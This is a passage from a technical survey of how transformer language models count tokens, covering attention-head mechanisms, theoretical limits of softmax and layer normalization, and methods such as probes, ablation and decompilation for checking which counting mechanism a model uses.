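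The same contrast appears in two pretrained language models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, which had to count records scattered through passages of about 10,000 tokens. When they answer directly, many heads each attend to most of the records, but individual heads attend more to records in certain places, so the arrangement is between an ensemble and a division of labour. These heads are mainly in layers 22 to 29 of Qwen and 30 to 36 of Gemma, not in the first layer as in the small model. Disabling a selected group of them changed the answers by 55% of the true count in Qwen and 25% in Gemma. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed them by 4% and 6%.

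When the language models list the records first, other heads attend to the next record. Disabling these heads raised the rate at which the models missed the next record by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, while disabling random heads raised it by 10 and 7 points. With the next-record heads disabled, the final count failed in every case, but disabling random heads also raised its failure rate by 37 and 57 points, so a long count is easy to disrupt.

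### Heads that count down and heads that count objects

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an openly available model, to write sentences of a given length, such as ten words. They found three heads in one layer that track how much of the sentence remains and divide the work much as Haiku's boundary heads do. One head's output is largest fairly early in the sentence, another's begins to grow around the middle, and the third's peaks at the end. All three share the same keys and values, so the differences in their attention must come from their queries. The keys and queries lie on matching curves, as in Haiku.

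Dunefsky and colleagues intervened on the stored target length but not on the three countdown heads, which they identified by the size of their outputs. They ran the model on two prompts with different lengths and copied its internal vectors from one run to the other at the token "-word", which follows the number in the prompt. Up to about layer 18, this made the model much more likely to end the sentence at the copied length. In a second experiment, the prompt contained two random strings of equal length, and the model had to end a third. Copying the vectors at the closing quotation marks of the first two changed the predicted length of the third.

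In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) examine how Qwen2.5-VL-7B counts objects in pictures. They used 100 pairs of images that differed only in the number of black dots, and copied internal vectors from the model's run on one image of each pair into its run on the other. Before layer 15, the answer depended mainly on the vectors of the image tokens. In later layers, it depended increasingly on the vector of the last prompt token. When they copied the output of one head at a time, 43 of the 784 heads noticeably shifted the answer.

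Che and colleagues divide the important heads into those that take number information from the image and those that combine information already present in the text positions. They base this division on where the heads attend and which words their outputs resemble. The interventions show that the heads affect the count, but they don't test whether the heads play these separate roles.

### What a one-layer model could copy

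Haiku's first-layer heads read only the token embeddings and positions, so a one-layer model with several heads could build a similar curve. It could even do so without positional encodings. As in the space-counting model, a head that attends only to BOS and n matching tokens gives the matches a share of n/(n + w), where w is the weight of BOS relative to one match. Two heads with different values of w cover different ranges:

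| Matching tokens | Share if w = 1 | Share if w = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 11 | 0.917 | 0.524 |

The first head is better at separating 1 from 2, and the second is better at separating 10 from 11. If the heads write in different directions, the sum of their outputs follows a curve as the count increases. It is unclear whether training finds this solution. Many of the one-layer counting models have a single head, and the majority model has 16 heads but only needs to compare two counts.

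Other parts of the mechanism need more than one layer. A second layer can refine an estimate or compare it with a line width because an earlier layer has already computed those numbers.

Unequal token lengths are a smaller obstacle, since the values can contain the lengths, as in the simplified head. The number of tokens in a line also gives a good estimate of the number of characters, and Haiku's heads start from an average token length and correct it. An error of a few characters often doesn't matter for a line break. The toy histogram and bracket models have no similar estimate to start from, and their answers have to be exact.

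Pretraining explains why heads in Haiku respond to @@. This response doesn't help with counting characters in prose, so we wouldn't expect a model trained only to count to learn it. But heads can take on different functions without pretraining. The four-layer listing model was trained on a single task in which every character was one token, and its second-layer and last-layer heads still came to do different things.

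## How high a single attention layer can count

A head that compares the counted tokens with one fixed token gives a different output for every count, but the outputs get closer together as the count grows. Shaffy and colleagues calculate how large a model's parameters must be for a read-out to recover the count from these outputs. Their space-counting model has one attention head followed by the read-out, with no feed-forward layer, residual connection or positional encoding. Its query, key and value matrices leave the vectors unchanged. An input contains n spaces, m letters and one boundary symbol, with n + m at most L.

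### Why neighbouring counts crowd together

With γ again the boundary symbol's attention weight relative to one space, an input of n spaces and no letters puts the head output this far along the straight line from the boundary symbol's embedding to that of a space:

$$\lambda_n = \frac{n}{n+\gamma}.$$

One more space moves the output by

$$\lambda_{n+1} - \lambda_n = \frac{\gamma}{(n+\gamma)(n+1+\gamma)}.$$

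The 1/(c + 1) rule is the case γ = 1.

| γ | Step from 0 to 1 | Step from 99 to 100 | First step relative to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.000099 | 5,050 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0025 | 3.9 |
| 20,000 | 0.0000500 | 0.0000495 | 1.01 |

A regression read-out applies the same multiplier everywhere on the line, so each space can add 1 to its output only if the steps are equal. A large γ makes the steps nearly equal, because a hundred spaces then barely change the total weight, but it also makes them very small.

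### How large γ has to be

In the simplest solution, the read-out multiplies the spaces' share by γ. Each letter gets the same attention weight as a space but adds nothing to the answer, which is therefore

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\gamma n}{n+m+\gamma}.$$

This is too low by n(n + m)/(n + m + γ). The error is largest for an input of L spaces and no letters, where it equals L²/(L + γ). For L = 100 and γ = 20,000, the error is 10,000/20,100 = 0.4975, so the model computes 99.5025 and rounds it to 100. Even on this input, the boundary symbol gets 99.5% of the attention. Setting γ = 2L² works in the same way for any L.

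A different multiplier allows a smaller γ. If the answers are slightly too high for middling counts and slightly too low for the highest ones, γ ≈ 3,431 is enough for L = 100. But no linear read-out can manage with 2,450 or less, and three counts are enough to prove it. The head output for 50 spaces lies a fraction

$$\frac{100+\gamma}{2\,(50+\gamma)}$$

of the way from the output for 0 to the output for 100, and a linear read-out preserves that fraction. With γ = 1,000, the fraction is 0.524, so a model that answers 0 and 100 correctly gives 52.4 for 50 spaces. Spreading the discrepancy over all three counts still leaves an error of about 1.2. In general, γ has to exceed roughly L²/4, and no finite γ makes every answer exact before rounding.

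The multiplier makes the parameters large. It is the dot product of the read-out vector and the embedding of a space, so two vectors with a norm (length) of √20,000, or about 141, can produce a multiplier of 20,000. This norm grows in proportion to L. A large γ needs much smaller parameters because it is the exponential of a difference between scores. For a γ of 20,000, that difference is the natural logarithm of 20,000, or about 9.9, which a boundary embedding with a norm of 6.3 can produce in 16 dimensions.

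### Normalization after attention turns the count into an angle

The sums that unnormalized linear attention computes lie at equal distances along a ray. Softmax compresses this ray into the line segment described above.

Layer normalization after attention bends the segment into an arc. Softmax divides every contribution by the total attention weight, and normalization then divides by the spread of the resulting vector, so the total weight cancels. Letters drop out if all the entries of their embedding are equal, because normalization subtracts the mean. What remains is a vector A + nC, scaled to a fixed length, where A comes from the boundary symbol and C from one space. If A and C are at right angles and C is ω times as long as A, the scaled vector turns through the angle

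$$\theta_n = \arctan(\omega n).$$

A read-out that measures the sine of this angle and divides it by ω gives

$$\hat{y} = \frac{n}{\sqrt{1+\omega^2 n^2}}.$$

With ω = 0.001, the answer for 100 spaces is 99.504, which rounds to 100. The range from 0 to 100 takes up less than 6 degrees of the circle.

The read-out now has to multiply by 1/ω = 1,000 instead of 20,000, because the spaces enter the divisor differently. Softmax divides by a quantity proportional to 1 + n/γ, whereas normalization divides by one proportional to √(1 + ω²n²). If the spaces contribute a tenth as much as the boundary symbol, the first divisor grows by 10% and the second by only 0.5%. The spaces can therefore contribute more before the arc curves noticeably than before the steps along the segment become noticeably uneven, which allows larger steps between counts on the arc.

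The largest norm still goes up. After normalization, the vector has a fixed length of √d, where d is the number of dimensions, so a longer embedding no longer helps. The read-out vector alone has to supply the rest of the multiplier, which takes a norm of 250 in 16 dimensions. Many models also rescale each entry after normalization by a learned factor, called the gain. The gain can supply part of the multiplier, so it and the read-out vector can each have a norm of about 19.

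### Normalization before attention

Normalizing the embeddings before attention leaves the outputs on a straight segment but limits γ. Every embedding then has length √d, so the difference between two scores can't exceed 2√d and γ can't exceed e^{2√d}. In 16 dimensions, this limit is about 2,981. Counting to 111 requires a γ above 3,025, so a 16-dimensional model can't do it, however large its read-out vector. In 64 dimensions, the highest possible count is close to 6,000.

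This cap depends on the model's simplifications. A learned gain removes it by lengthening the normalized vectors. Learned query and key matrices, which ordinary transformers have, also remove it. The cap doesn't affect linear attention, because its steps are equal.

The table gives the growth rates that Shaffy and colleagues prove for regression at a fixed number of dimensions. Its last column gives the largest norm in one working construction for L = 100 and d = 16.

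| Attention | Normalization | Growth of the largest norm | Norm for L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | Constant | 2 |
| Softmax | After attention, learned gain | L^(3/4) | 19 |
| Softmax | None | L | 141 |
| Softmax | Before attention, learned gain | L | 84 |
| Softmax | After attention, no gain | L^(3/2) | 250 |
| Softmax | Before attention, no gain | No norm suffices beyond a finite L | None can work above L = 110 |

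These constructions aren't always the most efficient. For example, the solution with γ ≈ 3,431 lowers 141 to 59. But the growth rates hold for every solution, because Shaffy and colleagues prove matching lower bounds.

The ranking still depends on which parts of the model have learned weights. Each vector's norm is limited separately, so splitting a multiplier into more factors allows each norm to be smaller. If the unnormalized model also had a learned value matrix, three factors would produce the multiplication by 2L², and each would need to grow only as L^(2/3). In the model with a learned gain, a value matrix would act before normalization, so it couldn't strengthen the read-out of the arc, and the norms would still need to grow as L^(3/4). For large enough L, the unnormalized model would then need smaller norms than the model with a learned gain.

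### Choosing the nearest count instead of computing it

A classification read-out doesn't have to even out the steps. It only has to determine which count's position is closest. If t is the position on the segment and t_c is the position that belongs to count c, the model can give count c the score

$$2\,t_c\,t - t_c^2 = t^2 - (t - t_c)^2.$$

The score is highest for the nearest position. Positions lie between 0 and 1, so the norm of each class vector stays below 2 for any L. Crowding brings neighbouring counts closer together but never changes their order, so classification works even with γ = 1. It also works with normalization before attention, where regression can only count up to a limit.

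However, the margin between the correct count's score and the next highest is the square of a very small step. With γ = 1, when the correct count is 99, its score is only about 0.00000001 higher than the score for 100. Better class vectors make the smallest margin shrink as 1/L³ instead of 1/L⁴.

Classification also takes more memory, because every count needs its own vector and constant. With 16 dimensions and counts up to 1,000, the read-out stores 17,017 numbers, compared with 16 for regression. Shaffy and colleagues show that the number of bits a classifier must store is proportional to L log L, while a regression model without normalization can store all its parameters in a number of bits proportional to log L. This comparison covers the stored parameters and assumes that the model calculates exactly.

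### What training found

Shaffy and colleagues trained both read-outs from random starting points on the model with normalization after attention and no gain. They used 16 dimensions, 64-bit numbers and L-BFGS, an optimisation method that estimates the curvature of the loss. After training, they checked every possible combination of spaces and letters (501,501 for L = 1,000).

Regression passed this check at every length. It placed the 1,001 counts within an arc of 0.0002 radians, although an arc of about 0.03 is narrow enough for the construction. Training kept narrowing the arc after all answers rounded correctly, because this still reduced the squared error. As a result, the read-out norms varied widely. For L = 300, three successful runs ended with norms of about 1,300, 720,000 and 760,000, so the norm of a freely trained model is a poor measure of what the task requires.

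A second experiment addressed this by capping the norm of every vector and looking for the largest input length, L, at which training still produced a perfect counter. The columns show this L.

| Cap on each norm | No normalization | After attention, no gain | After attention, learned gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 30 | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 300 | 500 | 200 | 5,000 |
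| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 10,000 |

Inverting the growth rates gives predicted exponents of 1, 2/3 and 4/3 for the three columns. The fitted slopes on logarithmic scales are 1.00, 0.68 and 1.00, so the first two match the predictions. The second decimal place is not reliable, because each fit has only five points and the tested lengths increase by factors of 2 to 2.5.

The exponent 4/3 remains unconfirmed. At a cap of 1,000, the construction with a learned gain counts to 20,000, but training failed at that length, so the optimiser set the limit there. Excluding that cap from the fit raises the slope only to about 1.15. The learned gain clearly helps, reaching at least ten times the length of either alternative at caps of 100 and above.

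The classifier's class vectors had norms below 7, and the counts spanned 1.7 radians. The smallest margin fell from about 0.001 at L = 100 to about 0.000001 at L = 1,000. At the longest length, one of three runs classified every input correctly, and the other two reached 99.99% and 99.8% accuracy.

The classifier did depend on one large number, a trainable factor that Shaffy and colleagues had to add to multiply all the scores. It grew to about 350,000 at L = 1,000. The factor doesn't change which count scores highest, so they divide it out of the norms and margins they report. Without it, the classifier got only 61% of inputs right at L = 100 after the same training time, because such small margins hardly affect the loss.

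The model without normalization was harder to train with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent. At L = 250, only one of six runs counted every input correctly after 20 million updates, and at L = 500 none did after 100 million. The norms soon reached the size that the theory requires, but γ grew much more slowly, even though it is the quantity that requires the least norm.

### Earlier explanations of the failure

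In *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers*, Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023) questioned the role of softmax and layer normalization in counting. They trained a one-layer model on grids of coloured cells to output, for each cell, the number of cells with the same colour. For background cells, the correct answer was always zero. The training grids were at most 6 × 6 cells. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

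| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 | 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard layer | 32 | 25 | 25 | 31 |
| Neither softmax nor normalization | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Normalization restored after attention | 100 | 99 | 81 | 30 |
| Normalization restored after the feed-forward layer | 97 | 75 | 41 | 28 |

In the successful model, each cell gave a weight of about 0.23 to every cell of its own colour and almost none to the others. Dividing the sum by 0.23 recovers the count at any grid size, and the model still scored 100% on 100 × 100 grids.

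Softmax makes this kind of parallel counting impossible only when the input has no boundary token. Ouellette and colleagues conclude that it is impossible in general, which is too strong because their grids contained no such token. Their experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of softmax, because no run kept softmax and removed only normalization, and the standard layer had a larger feed-forward network.

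The two rows with normalization restored agree better with the later theory. Shaffy and colleagues' arc also describes linear attention followed by normalization. Such a model can count accurately up to the maximum it has learned, but it loses accuracy beyond that. Ouellette and colleagues traced the errors to the vectors entering normalization. On 12 × 12 grids, predictions tended to be right when a vector's standard deviation was close to 0.001 and wrong when it was higher.

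A year earlier, normalization had appeared to help. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs a two-layer transformer that decides whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The first layer averages to get k/n, where k is the number of 1s and n is the length including a special first token. The feed-forward layer marks position k by comparing k/n with i/n, which is included in the positional encoding at each position i. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and the other even ones, and the difference between their outputs shows whether k is odd.

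The construction is correct at every length, but its output for even n is only ±2 tanh(c)/n², where c is a constant in the attention scores. With n = 100 and c = 1, the model assigns a probability of 50.004% to the right answer when k is odd. Layer normalization can enlarge the output to a fixed size, which makes the model's confidence the same at every length.

The two findings are compatible because the effect of normalization depends on what is being counted. Normalization discards a vector's overall size and keeps its direction. It therefore preserves the parity answer, which is a sign, but loses the number of matching cells, which is a magnitude, unless something else in the vector provides a scale. In the space-counting model, the boundary symbol provides that scale. The ratio between its contribution and that of the spaces survives as an angle, and a learned gain then makes the angle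 easier to read than the original segment.

Chiang and Cholak's remedy has a practical limit. Implementations of layer normalization add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and once the parity signal is smaller than this constant, the model's confidence falls again. Shaffy and colleagues also set the constant to zero, but this matters less for their model because the vector entering normalization is an average of embeddings and need not shrink as the input grows.

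### Dispersion and finite precision

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that softmax attention must disperse over long inputs. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no token among n can get a weight above e^δ/n. With a finite vocabulary, the scores in the kind of transformer the paper analyses have such a bound, so every weight approaches zero as n grows. In the paper's experiment, a head trained to find the largest of up to 16 items was 98.6% accurate with 16 items, 81.3% with 256 and 12.4% with 16,384.

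Unlike finding a maximum, which depends on one item, counting depends on all of them, so dispersion over the counted tokens does no harm in itself. But the boundary symbol's weight has to stay well above that of any single space, which requires a score difference of log γ. For L = 100, regression needs a difference of more than 7.8. Veličković and colleagues measured an average score spread of 5.7 and a maximum of 14.8 across the heads of Gemma 2B, a small open language model. With a spread of 5.7, the space-counting model could count to at most 35. The comparison is rough because Gemma's feed-forward layers can compensate for unequal steps.

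Chiang and Cholak had already proposed countering dispersion by multiplying all scores by the logarithm of the input length. In their experiments, this enabled models trained on short strings to recognise whether much longer ones began with a 1. It doesn't transfer directly to counting, because the ratio γ would change with input length and a read-out with one fixed multiplier couldn't correct for that.

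Barbero and colleagues prove a related result about whole models. If two inputs are identical except that one repeats the last token once more, their final vectors become arbitrarily similar as the inputs grow, provided the influence of positional information fades with distance. They call this representational collapse. In Gemma 7B, strings of 1s that differed in length by one token had nearly indistinguishable vectors at the model's numerical precision after about 50 tokens. The collapse came later for strings of varied digits.

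How soon rounding merges two counts also depends on which number the model stores. Language models often use bfloat16, a format in which numbers between 1/2 and 1 are 1/256 apart. With γ = 1, the counted tokens' share of the attention is 18/19 for a count of 18 and 19/20 for a count of 19, and both round to 243/256. The boundary symbol's weights, 1/19 and 1/20, stay distinct because the format is finer near zero. If the model stores the boundary symbol's weight instead, the first two counts to merge are 189 and 190.

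The results on dispersion and collapse are consistent with the constructions of Shaffy and colleagues. Those results describe what happens to a fixed model as its input grows, while Shaffy and colleagues choose the parameters to suit a given maximum length. For every L, some softmax regression model counts correctly up to L in exact arithmetic, but each of those models fails on long enough inputs.

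### Inputs longer than those in training

The model with γ = 20,000 fails in this way. It is correct for every count up to 100, but for 101 spaces it computes 100.49 and outputs 100. It outputs 198 for 200 spaces and 952 for 1,000.

Shaffy and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why trained models fail on longer inputs. Training might increase the norms only as far as the training lengths require. A longer input could then need larger norms than the model has, and no parameters within the same norm limits would work, whatever the training data. They present this as a hypothesis about larger models, since their proofs cover only a single layer. The usual explanation is instead that a model learns a shortcut that happens to work at the training lengths.

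The reported training runs show that norms can grow past the minimum. One run at L = 300 reached a norm of 760,000, which would have been enough to count to about 21,000 if the run had followed the arc construction exactly. A classification read-out has a simpler problem with longer inputs, because it has no trained vector for counts above its training range.

Evidence from a large model is suggestive at best. Shaffy and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, an open language model, to count one of two symbols in lists of 256 items. In its last layer, the average vectors for neighbouring counts between 91 and 100 were less than half as far apart as those between 1 and 10. A linear read-out fitted to the first layer's output was right 77% of the time for counts from 1 to 10 and 62% for counts from 91 to 100. But in the space-counting model, if letters and spaces have equal weight, using lists of the same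 length keeps n + m + γ constant and makes the steps equal, so the crowding in Qwen must have some other cause.

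## What shows that a model uses a given counting mechanism

Different mechanisms can produce correct counts, so high accuracy doesn't show which one a model has learned. The table ranks six kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, each with an example from a counting model.

| Evidence | What it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A hand-written solution | The mechanism is possible | One hand-built head solves the majority task, though training seldom finds such weights |
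| An attention pattern | Information from certain tokens reaches a position | In the bracket task, each 1 attends to the brackets before it |
| A probe | The internal vectors contain the count | A classifier reads the count from the listing model's vectors, though the list's length also gives it away |
| Artificial inputs to one component | The component computes a certain function | Mixtures of embeddings test what the histogram model's feed-forward layer responds to |
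| Ablation or edited attention | The answer depends on a certain part | Removing the dimensions that hold the count disrupts Haiku's line breaks |
| Inputs with changed statistics | The model learned one of two rules that agree in training | A model that relies on four closing brackets miscounts when there are three |

The first three leave the model's computation undisturbed, so none of them can show that the answer depends on what they identify.

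### Attention patterns can mislead

An attention pattern shows which tokens a head reads but not what the rest of the model does with them. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested how much these patterns reveal about models that process two types of brackets. A string such as `[()]` is well formed, while `([)]` is not. Given the beginning of a string, the models had to predict the closing bracket that came next. They had two layers with one head each, and the brackets were nested at most four deep.

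The textbook method for matching brackets keeps a stack of those still open. In a transformer, this would correspond to a head that attends to the most recent open bracket, and earlier work had found such heads. Wen and colleagues found no such pattern in most of their models, although all were at least 97% accurate on strings of the trained lengths. They compared models trained from 40 random starting points on one string of 16 brackets. The average squared distance between two models' attention patterns was 2.20 with positional encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 between purely random patterns.

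Even a model with uniform attention can solve the task. Suppose the first layer marks every bracket with its type and depth, and the second layer gives each opening bracket and its matching closing bracket opposite values. Matched pairs then cancel, and only unclosed brackets contribute to the average. The attention pattern is the same for every string, so this calculation cannot be inferred from it. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention to be uniform and trained the rest of the model, accuracy exceeded 99%. Without positional encodings, such a model needs a start token like BOS, since it otherwise could not distinguish one opening bracket from four of the same type.

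Inspecting a single weight matrix can be just as misleading. Wen and colleagues prove that removing connections from a large random transformer can produce close approximations of two quite different smaller transformers, and that any chosen weight matrix can be identical in both approximations.

The models trained on strings of fewer than 28 brackets and did much worse on strings of 400 to 500, so the variety of attention patterns doesn't mean that they had all learned a general method. Accuracy on the long strings was higher in models where matched brackets came closer to cancelling, and training that encouraged cancellation improved it. Cancellation, which involves keys, queries and values together, was therefore more informative about the models than their attention patterns were. The patterns became much more alike, with an average distance of 0.24, when Wen and colleagues fixed the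 first layer's output to contain only type and depth.

### A count can be present but unused

A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict a quantity from another model's internal vectors. Because the probe learns its own read-out, its success doesn't show that the original model reads the quantity in the same way. The same difference between read-outs explains the gap between separation accuracy and learned accuracy in the majority model.

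Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, examined this gap in language models. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. The main prompts contained a passage that mentions animals and asked how many of one kind there are. Probes predicted the count with an R² above 0.99, but the model's answers were poor. Even when Garcia compared only the scores of the digits 1 to 9, the correct digit scored highest in 13.7% of cases, compared with 11% for guessing.

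The output layer scores each token in the vocabulary with a separate row of weights. Garcia measured the cosine similarity between the probe's direction and the rows for number tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The absolute similarity averaged 0.016 and was at most 0.032 in any layer, compared with about 0.013 for random directions. Garcia concludes that the model stores the count accurately, but in a direction that the output layer doesn't use.

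The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after several interventions.

| Intervention | Best of nine digits | Best of all tokens | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 0.0 | 7.2 |
| Output the probe's rounded prediction | 98.7 | not reported | 96.0 |
| Retrain the nine digit rows | 60.7 | 60.3 | 0.0 |
| Train small updates to the query and value matrices | 96.0 | 91.7 | 83.1 |

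The second row tests only the probe, because the probe supplies the answer. Retraining the digit rows is more informative. It changes 36,864 parameters but leaves the final vectors unchanged, so the improvement shows that those vectors contained information the original rows used poorly. The same procedure raised accuracy from 49.3% to 98.0% on counting characters and from 57.7% to 99.2% on list lengths. The procedure failed in free generation because the model didn't write a digit within the token limit.

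The last intervention trains 7.67 million parameters. Its free-generation result covers a mix of counting and addition prompts. When Garcia trained and tested on the animal prompts alone, three runs reached 94.5% to 97.0%.

These results support a gap between what the vectors contain and what the output layer uses. They are weaker evidence that the angle between two directions causes the failure:

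- Two other ways of finding the count's direction gave cosines of 0.038 and 0.040. Garcia describes these as near or below the random baseline, but they are about three times as high.
- When Garcia retrained the digit rows on counting prompts in another experiment, accuracy rose from 24.5% to 51.5% while the cosine reached only 0.028. A read-out can therefore improve greatly while the cosine stays within the range that Garcia calls nearly orthogonal.
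- On more natural prompts, the model answered 88.7% of questions correctly when it could write up to 15 tokens, although the cosine was just as low, at 0.015.
- On all 600 of the main test prompts, the unmodified model gave its highest score to something other than a digit, such as a space or a line break. The measurements therefore concern a position where the model wasn't about to answer.

Garcia attributes the errors that remain after retraining the digit rows to competition from other tokens. Such competition can't explain the 60.7%, because only the nine digits compete in that test. A new classifier fitted to the final-layer vectors reached 100%, which suggests that better rows exist.

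The success of the attention updates doesn't identify the original fault either, because they train the model to count. In a single-run comparison, updates to the feed-forward layers gave 96.0% accuracy in free generation, while updates to the query and value matrices gave 63.5%. The latter figure is far below the 94.5% to 97.0% reported for the same kind of update elsewhere in the paper. Garcia still prefers the query and value updates because they moved the correct digit closer to the top of the output scores. But the feed-forward result shows that a model can answer well without much improvement in the correct digit's rank.

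In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in seven language models that counted lists of 3 to 15 words. When a model answered incorrectly, a probe still recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of cases. A probe trained to predict the model's wrong answer succeeded in only 40% to 76%, so the true count was often easier to recover from the vectors than the answer the model was about to give.

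However, a probe trained on lists of up to ten words never gave the right count for longer lists, and its average prediction levelled off at about 9.9. One would expect this if the probe had learned to recognise a limited range of counts rather than a direction along which the count can grow indefinitely. Ait Hou and colleagues also state that a successful probe doesn't show that the output layer uses the probe's direction.

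### What interventions can establish

Researchers can test a component on artificial inputs, such as the mixtures of embeddings in the histogram model, to vary one quantity while holding the others fixed. The results describe the component correctly but may be irrelevant to the full model if attention never produces such mixtures.

Ablation tests a part within the full model, but the result can be hard to interpret. Setting a head's output to zero also removes any bias that other heads had compensated for, as in the majority model. Replacing the output with its average over many inputs removes only the variation between inputs. A part may also be in use even if removing it changes nothing, because other parts can supply the same information.

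An intervention may correct some errors without repairing the mechanism. Some of the models that Ait Hou and colleagues studied often gave a nearby even answer when the number of words was odd. Reversing and halving the output of a late feed-forward layer corrected 20% to 25% of these errors in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in a Gemma model with the same error pattern. In Qwen, it corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct answers wrong. The layer clearly affects the answer, but the same error may have different causes in different models.

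### Turning a trained model into a program

Most of these methods test one part of a model at a time. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, instead try to convert a whole trained transformer into a short program in D-RASP, a variant of RASP with softmax attention. This is the reverse of Yang and Chiang's constructions, which turn programs into weights.

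The method first translates the model exactly into a program, with a separate variable for each path that information can take through the network. One such variable might hold the average of the tokens weighted by a particular head. The translation is possible only if a linear map can replace each layer normalization without changing the model's behaviour much. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so a model with one layer of four heads becomes a program of 56 lines, while a model with four such layers becomes one of more than 16 million lines.

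The method then prunes the program. Trainable gates switch lines off and replace their results with constants. The training objective balances closeness to the original model against having fewer lines. Where possible, the method also replaces matrices and feed-forward functions with simple operations from a library, such as "select the tokens equal to the current one".

Huang and colleagues score faithfulness by match accuracy, the share of inputs for which the program makes the same predictions as the model at every position that contributed to the training loss. The program must therefore reproduce the model's mistakes too. They count a decompilation as successful if the match accuracy is at least 90%. The models trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens, but the program has to match them on inputs of up to 150.

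Two tallying tasks gave especially simple programs. In one, the model identifies the most frequent symbol in a sequence, and in the other it determines whether 0s or 1s are in the majority. The three-line program for the most frequent symbol averages the tokens, scores each symbol based on its share, and picks the symbol with the highest score. A one-layer and a four-layer model both reduced to this program, and the majority program has the same form. Neither program has to convert proportions back into counts.

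For each of these tasks, Huang and colleagues also trained ten models from different random starting points. All ten yielded the same program, although different connections survived pruning. Models can therefore share an algorithm even when their internal details vary in the way Wen and colleagues found.

A model that read a single type of bracket, nested at most four deep, did use BOS as a reference. Its program gives every visible token equal weight, which produces the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and BOS. The feed-forward layer then applies three rules:

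- An opening bracket can follow if the difference between the two bracket shares is less than four times the share of BOS.
- A closing bracket can follow if the difference is positive.
- The string can end if the difference is zero.

For BOS (, the shares are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The difference of 1/4 is positive and less than four times 1/4, so either bracket can follow, but the string can't end yet. Programs for depths of two and twelve work similarly but give opening and closing brackets different weights.

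The model for depth three made no errors on long strings, but the method couldn't decompile it because its layer normalization couldn't be made linear. The method failed for the same reason on four other models trained on formal languages, which also handled long inputs. A failed decompilation is therefore not evidence that a model lacks a simple mechanism. The method would probably also miss the mechanism in Shaffy and colleagues' model, because it relies on nonlinear normalization to turn the count into an angle.

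No readable program emerged for parity. The best model reached 93.9% accuracy on the trained lengths but 63.2% on the longest inputs. One did emerge for the task that Huang and colleagues call "Count", but that task involves counting up rather than tallying. Given 14 and 19, for example, the model writes 14 15 16 17 18 19. The program's main step maps each number to the next.

Huang and colleagues conclude that models that can be decompiled also tend to work on longer inputs. In their main set of algorithmic tasks, a model could be decompiled exactly when it worked on longer inputs, but there were exceptions in the repeated training runs. In a task with three interleaved majority problems, two of ten models could be decompiled, although none of the ten reached 90% accuracy on the longest inputs.

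A readable program with high match accuracy is good evidence because it predicts the whole model's behavior. But the 90% threshold allows the program's and model's outputs to differ on up to one input in ten, which could include most of the near ties in a majority task. The method also fits some parts of the program to the model's outputs, so not every line comes directly from the weights.

### A worked check

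Consider a one-layer model with positional encodings and a causal mask. It reads BOS followed by 0s, 1s and commas, and at the last token it reports the number of 1s. Suppose every training input contains exactly four commas and equally many 0s and 1s, up to 50 of each. Three rules are then correct on all training inputs:

- The BOS rule divides the attention share of the 1s by the share of BOS.
- The comma rule divides the share of the 1s by the share of the commas and multiplies the result by four.
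- The position rule takes the position of the last token, subtracts 5 for BOS and the commas, and halves the result.

A probe can't distinguish the rules on these inputs, since the count follows from the position. The table lists inputs that make it possible to tell the rules apart. Each has 45 tokens, so the position rule always gives 20.

| Input after BOS | True count | BOS rule | Comma rule | Position rule |
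|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ones, 20 zeros, 4 commas | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 ones, 30 zeros, 4 commas | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 ones, 22 zeros, 2 commas | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 20 ones, 19 zeros, 4 commas, a second BOS | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 12 ones, 30 zeros, 2 commas | 12 | 12 | 24 | 20 |

The prediction for a second BOS assumes that the head gives both BOS tokens the same weight. This test can also mislead if the model gets the position from attention instead of from its positional encoding. Under uniform attention, one BOS gets 1/45 of the weight, and adding a second raises the total BOS weight to 2/45. The model would then compute a position of 22.5, and the position rule would give 8.75, close to the 10 that the BOS rule predicts. The input with only 10 ones avoids this problem because it changes neither the number of BOS tokens nor the length.

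The model may also use BOS and the commas together. If it weights them equally, each training sequence has five reference tokens. Replacing two commas with 0s leaves three, so the answer for 20 ones rises to 20 × 5/3, or about 33. Adding a second BOS instead gives six and lowers the answer to about 17.

Interventions inside the model can also help distinguish these rules. If the head can no longer attend to BOS, the BOS rule loses its reference and its answer should move to the top of the model's range, while the comma rule still gives 20. Blocking attention to the commas should have the opposite effect. If the last token stays in place but gets the positional encoding for position 65, the position rule should give 30 and the other two should still give 20.

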